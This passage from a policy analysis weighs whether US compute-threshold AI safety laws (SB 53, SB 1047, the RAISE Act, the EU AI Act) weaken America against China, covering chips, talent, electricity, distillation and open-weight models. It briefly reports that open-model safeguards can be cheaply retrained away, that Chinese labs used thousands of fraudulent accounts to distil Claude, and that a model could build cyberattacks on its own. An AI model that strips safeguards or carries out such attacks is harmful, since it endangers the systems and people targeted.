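Chinese developers have therefore depended heavily on foreign chips, many of them outside China. ServerNews, a Russian technology site, cites a South China Morning Post report that Chinese companies had remote access to the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and would have 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 capacity is about 12 times Horinger's and nearly equal to that of Colossus 2 alone.

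Smugglers also bring AI chips into China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that they brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because there are no public records of smuggled chips.

*AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) describes how Washington and the American laboratories moved against smuggled chips, rented chips and the copying of American models in November 2026. The rule on rented chips took effect on November 19. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The forecast of 2.8 million H100-equivalents predates this rule and may now be much too high.

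The rule could slow Chinese laboratories by months. The Business Times reported, from unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost access to these chips entirely. That would delay each model by about six months. No published evidence suggests that SB 53 or the European duties have delayed an American developer by anywhere near that long.

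### How chips translate into months

A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how much lead time a chip advantage is worth. Epoch AI estimates that the compute in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. If two countries use the same methods and put the same share of their chips into training, then:

lag in years ≈ log(compute ratio) / log(5)

With Liang's ratio of 20, the lag works out to 1.9 years, close to the two years he gave investors, and with a ratio of five it is one year. The measured gap is three to eight months, so Chinese developers must be making up much of the difference in other ways. They have trained efficiently and learned from American models, and American companies use many of their chips to serve customers rather than to train models.

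The best-known estimates of what chip exports would do come from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. In late 2025 it calculated how much computing power the United States and China would each add in 2026 under different export policies. The American addition ranged from about 31 times China's, with no exports and no smuggling, to about twice China's, with very large exports. If those additions alone decided the size of each country's training runs, the same formula would give a lag of 26 months in the first case and five in the second.

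Those lags are too simplified to be forecasts, because both countries already had chips and Chinese developers don't depend on scale alone. But the lags under the two export policies differ by 21 months. Even if that gap were overstated by a factor of ten, the choice between the policies would matter more than a one-off delay of two weeks.

Policy has both loosened and tightened since then. Trump loosened it in December 2025 by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. In January 2026 the Commerce Department said it would consider applications case by case and capped sales to China at half the volume sold in the United States. Chinese officials discouraged purchases because they wanted companies to buy domestic chips.

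The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank that favours strict controls, thinks large chip sales to China would do lasting damage. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s exported in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so three million would equal 37 Horingers. If five American developers each had Anthropic's compliance costs, the total would be enough to rent about 6,200 H100s for a year, about a five-hundredth of the three million chips.

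The November rule moved back towards tighter controls. In Parekh's illustration, the American lead grows from between three and six months to nine months. Those figures are a commentator's guess, but it is plausible that the lead would grow.

### Capital

American companies also have far more money. Stanford University's AI Index counted $109 billion of private investment in American AI in 2024, nearly 12 times the roughly $9 billion in China. The count leaves out most government funding, which matters more in China, and what large companies spend on their own data centres.

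Company spending plans show a similar imbalance. In early 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together expected to invest about $650 billion that year, most of it in data centres and equipment. The Financial Times reported that ByteDance planned to spend 160 billion yuan, or about $23 billion. Alibaba had promised 380 billion yuan over three years, or roughly $18 billion a year. The four American companies would outspend the two Chinese ones by about 16 to one.

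Compute-threshold rules could in theory weaken this advantage by making investors nervous, but there is little sign of that so far. In November 2026, ten months after SB 53 took effect, Fortune reported from Anthropic's securities filing that the company had committed to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is about 140 times Epoch AI's $6.4 billion estimate of Horinger's capital cost. Regulation may have deterred some investors, but too few to stop the largest build-out in the industry's history.

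Export controls make extra money less useful to a Chinese developer. An American company with another billion dollars can order more of Nvidia's best chips, though it may have to wait for them. A Chinese company may have to buy slower domestic chips, rent chips abroad or pay a mark-up for smuggled ones.

### Talent

Talent is the input in which China has gained the most. MacroPolo, a think tank run by the Paulson Institute, traced the careers of researchers whose papers appeared at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. It treated them as roughly the top 20% of the field:

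| Share of leading AI researchers | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Took their first degree in China | 29% | 47% |
| Took their first degree in the United States | 20% | 18% |
| Worked in China | 11% | 28% |
| Worked in the United States | 59% | 42% |

The United States was still the largest employer in 2022, but it depended on people who had studied abroad, above all in China. The figures are four years old, and conference papers are a worse measure of talent than they used to be because the leading laboratories now keep much of their best work secret.

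Most of the Chinese researchers who had settled in the United States seem to have stayed. The Carnegie Endowment tracked 100 leading Chinese scientists who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at one in 2025. The bigger change is that many younger researchers never leave China. In 2025 the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, looked at the researchers who wrote DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never studied or worked abroad.

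American immigration policy affects this balance more directly than a transparency law does. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee, at first for one year, on new petitions for H-1B visas, the usual route for skilled foreign workers. The fee applied to people coming from abroad but not to most foreign graduates already in the country. A laboratory that paid the fee for 216 recruits would spend as much as Anthropic's total yearly compliance bill in the worked example.

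A company that pays researchers $500,000 or more a year can absorb such a fee for someone it badly wants. Universities and young start-ups often can't, and many foreign researchers begin their American careers there. The greatest loss may be the students who decide not to come, but there is no good estimate of how many of them would have become AI researchers.

### Electricity

Energy is China's clearest advantage. The country generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and is building new supply much faster. Yew and Wen (2026) argue in *China's electricity advantage in the AI race* that this expansion could help China narrow the gap in AI.

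Abundant power lets Chinese companies run chips that would be unattractive elsewhere. The Horinger site has 170 megawatts of power capacity for chips and other computing equipment, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. A real H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network. Epoch AI projects that the site's power capacity will double by early 2028, while its computing power will grow by only about three-quarters.

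Cheap electricity saves relatively little money. Running 170 megawatts all year at an assumed 5 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $75 million, while Horinger's $6.4 billion capital cost, spread over five years, comes to almost $1.3 billion a year. Free electricity would cut the combined annual cost by less than 6%.

China's advantage in electricity would matter much more if American companies had chips they couldn't power. A data centre that waits a year for a grid connection loses a year of its chips' useful life, and newer chips soon outperform them. So far, China's shortage of chips has been the more serious constraint, since Chinese developers need chips as well as electricity to train models.

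### What Chinese developers say holds them back

Chinese developers mostly name chips as their main constraint. In a 2024 interview, Liang said that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026, Chinese technology leaders lowered expectations about the race with the US, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026). One of them, Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20% or less.

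Developers who make these statements have an interest in blaming chips. They may hope Washington will loosen its controls, and a chip shortage gives them an excuse if a model disappoints. Chinese executives may also be reluctant to complain in public about Beijing's filing regime. But the companies' actions are consistent with the statements. Moonshot gave up revenue by turning away new subscribers after K3's launch because it lacked computing power.

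### Learning from American models

Distillation is one way to catch up without as many chips. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. These answers may include worked solutions or long records of the stronger model writing code and using tools. Learning from finished examples takes much less computation than discovering the same methods by trial and error.

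In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If each answer averaged 2,000 tokens, the three companies collected about 32 billion tokens, which would have cost around $480,000 at $15 per million. Those tokens equal about a thousandth of the 33 trillion in V4-Pro's training data, so distillation supplies a small amount of unusually valuable material but doesn't replace pre-training.

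Distillation may explain why Chinese models are uneven. Mowshowitz thought K3 was "somewhat distilled" and closer to the American models in its later training than in its pre-training. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible reason for K3's poor results on hacking. A model can learn to imitate good answers on common tasks and still fail on problems it has seen few examples of.

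People disagree about how capable a model a developer can build through distillation. A White House memorandum of April 23, 2026 said that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic replied the next day, in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (2026), that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer always was, citing the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.1.

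GLM-5.3, a later version of that model, partly supports Lebovic's view. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write that it was strong at building complete cyberattacks on its own, five months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could do so. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so Z.ai could not simply have bought its answers. The company may have learned from other American models, or developed the same ability mostly on its own. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but Barry also ranked GLM-5.3 as the strongest open-weight model on cybersecurity.

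Distillation also affects how much a safety rule would weaken the American lead. Outsiders can't distil a model until they can use it, so if a rule delayed an American release by two weeks, anyone waiting to distil that model would be delayed by two weeks as well. The delay would still help Chinese developers who were catching up through their own research, but it would help those relying on distillation much less.

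### Do export controls make China self-sufficient?

Supporters of chip sales say export controls backfire by sending Nvidia's customers to Huawei. Critics of the controls add that developers who are short of chips learn to do more with fewer.

Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash appears to have matched V4-Pro's performance with about a third of the pre-training compute.

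However, China's efficiency gains close the gap only until American laboratories adopt them. DeepSeek publishes many of its methods, and an American laboratory can apply them to far more chips. If both sides can train the same model with half as many operations, the American laboratory can still train a much larger one. Developers also have good reason to be efficient even without controls, because it saves them money.

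The argument about chips is harder to dismiss, because Chinese memory production is growing quickly and Huawei has more customers than it would in an open market. But Beijing made semiconductor independence a national goal years before the United States restricted AI chips in 2022, so selling H200s probably wouldn't end that effort. Chinese developers also don't seem to prefer domestic chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will keep choosing Western chips for training when they can get them.

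If the controls were already backfiring, China's output should be approaching what imports would have supplied. CFR's estimate for the H200 suggests this won't happen before 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could supply in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

The critics could still be right about the 2030s. Huawei's long-term plan is to stack circuits vertically, which would let it fit more computing power on a chip without the most advanced manufacturing equipment. Epoch AI doesn't expect Huawei's first AI chip of that kind until 2030.

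## Do the rules weaken American open-weight models against Chinese ones?

China trails the United States in chips and in its best models, but it leads in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Compute thresholds probably didn't cause that lead. Chinese developers moved ahead before any threshold-based requirements took effect, and no American open-weight model has a public training-compute estimate above 10^26 FLOP. Critics have a stronger argument about future rules, because a company can't take back a model's weights after publishing them, even if a later law makes it responsible for them.

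### Why open weights are the hardest case

A company that sells access to a closed model runs it on computers the company controls, so it can block a user who asks for help with a cyberattack, fix a weakness it discovers later, or switch the model off. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can't do any of this to the copies other people hold. It also can't see what they ask the model or what the model answers. Those people can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, for a tiny fraction of what it cost to make.

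Duties that apply before release still make sense for an open model. The developer can test it and publish the results, although it has to consider what the model could do once someone removes its safeguards. Duties that apply after release are harder to carry out, because the developer may not hear about incidents it is supposed to report and can't shut down copies that other people have downloaded.

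### Modified copies under SB 1047

The bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have required developers to consider other people's changes to their models. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) uses the term "covered model derivative" for exact copies of a covered model, copies combined with other software, and some fine-tuned copies. The original developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a cyberattack on infrastructure that did $500 million in damage. It could not have released the model if the risk was unreasonable.

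Responsibility passed to whoever did the fine-tuning once they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. At $2 per chip-hour, that much computing costs about $42 million, so very few companies would have reached the threshold. The drafting was inconsistent about smaller modifications. Read literally, the definition excluded fine-tuned copies that cost $10 million or less, but the developer still had to explain in its safety protocol how it assessed the risks of later modifications, including the removal of safeguards, whatever they cost.

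The Accountable AI essay *SB 1047* defended the bill's treatment of open models. It granted that the original shutdown rule was incompatible with them, but noted that the amended rule covered only copies in the developer's custody. Meta would therefore, it argued, have been responsible for its own safety practices and not for versions that other people ran. The essay is right about shutdown but otherwise too generous to the bill, because the duty of reasonable care extended to derivatives wherever they ran. Before publishing a covered model, Meta would have had to assess what other people could turn it into. That is much harder to do for an open model than for a closed one, though supporters might say that any developer ought to do it.

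The bill would also have given Chinese models a small advantage. It covered a large fine-tune only if the underlying model was covered. A Californian company planning to spend $50 million on fine-tuning could have avoided the duties by starting from a Chinese model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

### What the current laws do

SB 53 dropped the idea of derivatives. It has no exemption for open weights, and publishing them counts as deploying a model. AGORA's copy of the statute defines deployment as making a model available for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". A large frontier developer must therefore publish its risk assessments before or together with the weights of a frontier model. The duty to secure weights covers only "unreleased" ones, so it doesn't stop a company from publishing them. The deadline for reporting an incident runs from the day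 the developer discovers it, and a developer that can't see how people use its model will discover fewer incidents.

SB 53 covers a company that fine-tunes someone else's model only if the company itself used more than 10^26 operations. So a start-up that downloads a frontier model and spends $1 million adapting it has no duties under it.

Under SB 53, information doesn't count towards catastrophic risk if people can already get it from a public source "other than a foundation model". That exception could annoy an American developer that competes with Chinese open models. Even if a free Chinese model already explains some dangerous procedure, the American company must still treat its own model's ability to explain it as a possible risk. Under SB 1047, the company could have pointed to the Chinese model, provided that model was below the bill's threshold. SB 53 doesn't prohibit the release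 in such a case, but the company must follow its own safety framework.

The RAISE Act uses the same definitions. Its text on the New York State Senate site also exempts academic research at accredited colleges in the state and preserves a company's right to argue that someone else was responsible for a harm, and both provisions help open developers. Unlike SB 53, the original Act also covered models distilled from frontier models at a computing cost of more than $5 million, according to a client alert on JD Supra. It could therefore have applied to a small open model that a laboratory made from its large closed one, but the 2026 amendment dropped that provision.

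In the EU, open-source models lose their exemptions once they reach the systemic-risk class. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that retrains a model heavily enough to become its provider has to document only its own changes. The threshold for becoming the provider is a third of the compute used to train the original model, a figure many companies won't know. The law firm Freshfields notes that a company that can't estimate this figure should use a threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

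| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 and RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption for open weights | None | None | Partial, and none for models with systemic risk |
| Copies outside the developer's control | Reasonable care that they pose no unreasonable risk | No separate duty | Part of the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk |
| Shutdown or recall | Developer must be able to shut down copies it controls | No duty | Commission can order a withdrawal or recall |
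| When a fine-tuner takes on duties | At 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million | Above 10^26 operations of its own | Above a third of the original compute |

### How far ahead China is in open models

Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. By March 2026, people had downloaded Chinese models 1.15 billion times and American ones 723 million times. Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 942 million of the Chinese downloads, about twice the total for Meta's Llama. In February 2026, 70% of the new models that developers adapted from open ones were based on Chinese models.

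Later figures suggest that the gap grew. According to Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, Alibaba told Bloomberg in August 2026 that Qwen had passed 3 billion downloads in six months, while Hugging Face counted 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta in 2026. Alibaba's figure is self-reported and covers more than 460 models, so it isn't comparable with Lambert and Brand's. Hugging Face (2026) put the Chinese share of downloads over the previous year at 41%, the largest of any country.

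Download counts are a crude measure of use. An automated test that fetches the same file every night adds to the count each time, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers adds only one. Lambert and Brand also found that about three-quarters of downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. A model with 10 billion parameters would need about 1,700 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP, some fifty times as many as DeepSeek's V4-Pro, so the American thresholds are irrelevant to most of what people download.

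Traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, is a closer measure of actual use. In the week to November 22, 2026, it handled 210 trillion tokens. Six of the nine most-used models were Chinese and processed 111 trillion of those tokens. The other three were American, two of them closed, and processed 19 trillion. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th Straight Week* (2026) warns that these figures leave out the companies' own services, cloud platforms and chatbots, where most customers of OpenAI and Anthropic are likely to be.

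Chinese developers handle more of the traffic on OpenRouter, but a closed American model takes in more money than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro for writing software, the largest category of spending there. Claude Opus 5.5 took 22% of that spending and Kimi took 10.1%, according to the Chinese state outlet China.org.cn (陈 (2026), in *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus*).

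### Amazon's Ergo against Kimi K3.1 Pro

On December 1, 2026, Amazon released Ergo, its first open-weight model, which has 1.1 trillion parameters according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). Amazon (2026) compared it with Kimi K3.1 Pro on 12 tests. Ergo won all three of Amazon's private tests and one of the nine public ones. These are some of the scores:

| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) |
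|---|---|---|---|
| AI SWE (private; software tasks from Amazon's businesses) | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (private) | 20.5 | 13.1 | 60.1 |
| DeepSWE (public; software) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (public; coding) | 46.2 | 63.3 | 65.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 (public; science) | 21.3 | 35.7 | 61.2 |

This split may exist because Kimi trained on material close to the public tests, which would inflate its scores on them. Or Ergo may suit Amazon's tasks because Amazon built both, even though it kept the test data out of training. Raschka's measure favours the Chinese model, with Ergo about six months behind the best closed models and K3.1 Pro about three.

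Ergo is still a large improvement on other American open models. On AI SWE, Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 28.1 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 4.1. Ergo also cost less per task than Kimi ($1.41 against $1.58) and finished in two-thirds of the time. *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* (Fried, 2026) presents Ergo as a bid to offer businesses much cheaper AI, which is how Chinese developers have been winning customers.

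Before Ergo, American companies had struggled to keep up with Chinese labs on open models. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the largest and most capable open model had come from a Chinese lab in almost every month of the year. It named Thinking Machines Lab and Meta as the main American challengers.

### Which American open models do the thresholds cover?

Probably no American open-weight model is above the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The three models with public estimates over that level, two from xAI and one from Anthropic, were all released as closed models. The Meta and Nvidia models on Epoch AI's 2025 list fell between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

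Nobody appears to have published a compute figure for Ergo, but its size allows a rough estimate. If Ergo used the same proportion of its parameters per token as V4-Pro and trained on as many tokens, its pre-training took about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP. To pass 10^26 FLOP with that many tokens, it would need about 500 billion active parameters, almost five times as many as Kimi K3 has. GPT-OSS 120B, the larger of the two open models OpenAI released in August 2025, is smaller than Ergo. Even with all of its roughly 120 billion parameters active, it would have needed about 140 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

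OpenAI and Meta are very probably large frontier developers under SB 53 because of their other models. But the law requires a safety framework and a transparency report only for frontier models, so both companies can publish a smaller open model without writing either document for it.

The threshold leaves American companies plenty of room to compete. Kimi K3 probably took between 1 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP to pre-train. An American company could use five times the higher figure and publish the weights without taking on any state duties for that model. In Europe, the company would have the same duties for that model as Kimi K3's developer has for Kimi K3.

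### The Chinese lead came first

The order of events also counts against the rules as a cause:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 2022 | The American share of Hugging Face downloads, then over 60%, begins to fall |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 overtakes the best American open model in ratings by users of Arena, a site for blind comparisons |
| Late July 2025 | Chinese models pass American ones in total downloads |
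| August 2, 2025 | The EU's threshold duties begin |
| January 1, 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |
| January 2026 | Chinese models reach 73% of the traffic of leading open models on OpenRouter |
| Early May 2026 | Chinese models begin their unbroken weekly lead over American models on OpenRouter |

The first entry comes from The Decoder, which links the decline to the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose release allowed small teams to build their own models. The ratings and download totals come from Lambert and Brand. Chinese models passed American ones in downloads only days before the European duties began, but they had been catching up for months. They were 80 million downloads behind in March 2025 and 23 million ahead by the end of July.

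Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* (2026) traces much of the surge to DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper from a US congressional commission on China, attributes it to open release and low prices, which attract users whose improvements then attract more users. Both explanations fit the dates better than regulation does.

An opponent of SB 53 could point to the last entry in reply. In November 2025, only one of OpenRouter's nine most-used models was Chinese, and the Chinese models' weekly lead began four months after the law took effect. But two versions of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash account for almost three-quarters of the Chinese total in November 2026. That model is small and cheap, and its training compute is probably far below even the European threshold. No threshold duty prevents an American company from selling a model of that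 size for less.

American open models also did well under the new rules when companies chose to release them. Lambert and Brand measured each model's downloads against a benchmark based on leading models of similar size. GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had 17 to 20 times their benchmark downloads, while DeepSeek-V3.2 fell below its benchmark. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* said GPT-OSS was strong enough that the United States might regain the lead in open-model intelligence in 2026, even if fewer people used its models. The United States did not hold that lead for most of the year.

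### Why companies keep models closed

Companies' business models explain their choices about whether to release model weights better than the law does. In a July 2024 public letter supporting open models, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that selling access to AI models wasn't Meta's business. Giving Llama away therefore lost Meta little revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic do sell access, and a free copy of their best model would compete with the paid one.

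Amazon says customers asked for open weights so they could run a model on their own hardware or adapt it with their own data. Amazon also rents out computing power and designs chips, and it optimised Ergo for those chips. Nvidia sells chips too, and both companies can profit from a free model if it leads customers to buy more computing. All these companies would face the same state duties for a model above 10^26, so the law can't explain why only some publish their weights.

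Safety is the reason executives have given most explicitly. In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it made open. The same month, Sam Altman delayed GPT-OSS for more safety tests, noting that OpenAI could not withdraw the weights after releasing them. A company may cite safety when its real concern is revenue. In 2023, OpenAI cited both competition and safety for withholding details of how it had built GPT-4.

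Fear of copying probably also contributes, since Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude. If the weights were open, those companies could study and retrain the model directly.

Regulation may have played a part in Meta's retreat from open models. Zuckerberg's letter of July 2025 came a few days before the EU's threshold duties began, and Meta cited legal uncertainty when it refused to sign the code of practice. Meta ended the Llama line in 2025 but released new open models in the summer of 2026, when the European duties and SB 53 were both in force, so any effect of regulation was short-lived.

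### Could future rules deter open releases?

A company deciding whether to publish a model's weights has to consider future laws as well as current ones. If a legislature makes developers liable for modified copies, a company can withdraw a closed model before the law takes effect, but it can't recall weights it has already published. To take an invented example, suppose the company sees a 5% chance of such a law and expects $1 billion in claims if the law applies to old releases. The expected cost is $50 million, more than twice the yearly compliance bill in the worked example for Anthropic. A possible future law could therefore matter more to the company's decision than the existing rules.

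SB 1047 gives critics some reason to worry. It included the duty of care over derivatives, and it would have let a state agency set new compute thresholds from 2027. The agency could have lowered a threshold after a company had already trained a model below it.

The laws that followed are more reassuring. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 53's sponsors removed the attorney general's power to adjust definitions by regulation while the bill was before the legislature. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The yearly review of the definitions must consider advice from the open-source community, but only the legislature can change the definitions. New York's regulator has more freedom to write rules, so some uncertainty remains. Legislatures could remove most of the remaining worry by promising that any future duty over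 modified copies will apply only to models released after it passes.

Deterrence is hard to detect because nobody can count the models that companies decided not to publish. The absence of American open models above 10^26 is consistent with deterrence. But companies that wanted to publish the strongest model they could without triggering the duties would train it to just under the threshold, and Ergo and GPT-OSS appear to be far below it. The simpler explanation is that companies keep their largest models closed for revenue, since those models are the most expensive to make and the most valuable to sell.

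### Do the large laboratories gain from the rules?

Some critics suspect that the closed laboratories want safety laws because the laws hurt their open competitors. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, suggests that legislation may be a convenient way to control the market while cheap Chinese open models are reducing the laboratories' commercial advantage. The laboratories do have a commercial motive, since a business that moves its coding work from Claude to a free model stops paying Anthropic. A closed developer could also comply with a duty to recall models or monitor every user far more easily than an open one.

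The current state laws would do little to help large laboratories hold back open-weight competitors, because the main duties fall on the large laboratories and the competing open models are below the threshold. SB 1047 would have burdened open developers much more, but OpenAI opposed it and Anthropic asked the legislature to narrow it. OpenAI also publishes open models of its own.

The laboratories' next requests will be better evidence of their intentions. OpenAI's leaders have already called for a stronger SB 53. Outside audits and faster incident reports would burden OpenAI at least as much as its open rivals. Requiring developers to recall models or take responsibility for modified copies would favour closed developers over open ones, but it would do little to protect closed developers from Moonshot, because a state would struggle to punish a Chinese company. The burden would fall mostly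 on companies like Amazon, Meta and Nvidia, and customers who wanted open weights could still download Moonshot's Kimi.

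## Can safety rules help a country compete?

In principle, safety rules can help a country compete, but the compute-threshold laws now in force are probably too mild to help much. Supporters of safety rules say that customers will buy more from developers they trust, and that better security will keep Chinese spies away from unreleased models. Some add that slower American releases would also slow the Chinese developers who learn from them, or that modest rules now could prevent harsh ones after an accident. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues more generally that national security calls for stronger regulation and that scrapping oversight to win a race is self-defeating.

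### Regulation and innovation in other industries

The Porter hypothesis, named after the Harvard business scholar Michael Porter, is the idea that regulation can make companies more competitive. Porter and van der Linde (1995) argued in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* that well-designed environmental rules push companies to find waste and improve their products, and that the gains can exceed the cost of complying. Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995) replied in *Tightening Environmental Standards* that profit-seeking companies would usually find such savings without a law.

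Later tests found better evidence of extra innovation than of extra profit. Jaffe and Palmer (1997), in *Environmental Regulation and Innovation*, found that American industries spent more on research after their compliance costs rose, but did not produce more patents. Lanoie, Laurent-Lucchetti and colleagues (2011) surveyed about 4,200 factories in seven rich countries for *Environmental Policy, Innovation and Performance*. Stricter policy led to more environmental research, which helped business performance, but not by enough to cover the direct cost of the rules.

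Studies disagree about how environmental rules affect productivity. *Environmental Regulation and Productivity* (Berman and Bui, 2001) found that oil refineries around Los Angeles became more productive while local air rules tightened, even as refineries elsewhere became less so. *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* (Greenstone, List and Syverson, 2012) covered far more factories, across the whole country, and found that stricter air rules cut the productivity of polluting plants by about 2.6%. *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (Cohen and Tubb, 2018) combined 103 studies. Their results varied widely, and positive effects were more likely for whole countries or regions than for single companies.

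At least one famous piece of AI safety research has paid off commercially. Researchers who wanted models to follow human intentions developed a method of training them on people's ratings of their answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The method later made chatbots such as ChatGPT usable. But no law required OpenAI to do this work, so the case supports Porter's critics as much as it supports Porter.

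SB 53 also fits the hypothesis only in part. Porter wanted rules that set a demanding goal and let companies choose how to reach it. California lets developers choose their methods but barely sets a goal, so it gives them little reason to invent anything they weren't already working on.

### Do safeguards sell AI?

Several supporters of regulation treat trust as a commercial asset. Sheehan writes that many proposed rules only create ways to verify companies' claims, and that this would increase public confidence and adoption. CSIS says national legislation could strengthen foreign trust in American technology. The Stimson Center's *The Uncertain Future of AI Regulation in a Second Trump Term* cites surveys to argue that trust requires safeguards.

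People tell pollsters they want safeguards. *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026), an article on the news site ChinaTechNews, mentions polling in which about eight in ten Americans supported more regulation of AI. In *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a 17-country survey by Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, three-quarters of respondents said assurance mechanisms would make them more willing to trust AI systems.

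People don't always act on their distrust of AI. When Gillespie's team surveyed 47 countries for a 2025 follow-up, 66% of respondents used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it, so at least a fifth used it regularly without being willing to trust it. *The Digital Privacy Paradox* (Athey, Catalini and Tucker, 2017) found a similar gap in attitudes to privacy. Offering MIT students a free pizza for their friends' email addresses made them more willing to share the addresses, whatever they had said about privacy beforehand.

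Businesses and governments choose products more carefully than students do, and assurance can decide whether they buy. American federal agencies generally require cloud services to pass a standard security review called FedRAMP, so a supplier that hasn't passed loses the contract however good its product is. Australia and the Czech Republic barred DeepSeek's products from government systems in 2025 over data security concerns. There is also some evidence from trade. *Information Asymmetries as Trade Barriers* (Potoski and Prakash, 2009) found that countries where more companies adopted ISO 9000, a quality-management standard checked by outside auditors, tended to export more.

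None of these examples involves a compute threshold. FedRAMP and ISO 9000 give the buyer an independent certificate, whereas under SB 53 the developer describes its own precautions and nobody grades them. Illinois's published audits will be closer to certification when they begin in 2028. If large buyers started to require an audit report, which is only a possibility for now, American developers would have a selling point that their Chinese rivals lack.

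### What European buyers did

Europe is a good place to test the argument about trust, because its companies can choose between American and Chinese models. American developers have made more public safety commitments there than Chinese developers have. If buyers cared most about safety commitments, Chinese developers should be struggling to find European customers.

Instead, many companies have taken up Chinese open-weight models because the models are cheap and can run on the buyer's own machines. In an August 2026 commentary on Europe's demand for Chinese models, Zhang Ying reports that the German industrial company Siemens expanded its work with Alibaba Cloud and is building Qwen into its product-design software. Floxy, an Estonian company, cut its costs by about 92% when it moved to DeepSeek-V3. Zhang also cites an American company, the San Francisco start-up Lindy, which cut the cost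 of running its AI service by about 95% when it switched from Claude to DeepSeek-V4. Staying with Claude would have cost Lindy about 20 times as much, and a buyer would have to value Anthropic's safety policies, or the quality of its models, very highly to pay that much more.

These are success stories about individual companies, and the press is less likely to cover firms that tried a Chinese model and gave up. But the stories are consistent with the wider figures on the use of open models.

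In June 2026, the federal order against foreign access led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and Fable, which gave European buyers another reason to look for other suppliers. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, an article in the defence publication War on the Rocks, reports that the two models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days. Cloud providers commonly promise 99.9% availability in their contracts, which allows under nine hours of downtime a year. A European company that had built a product on Fable lost access for about 49 times that long, and neither it nor Anthropic could do anything about it.

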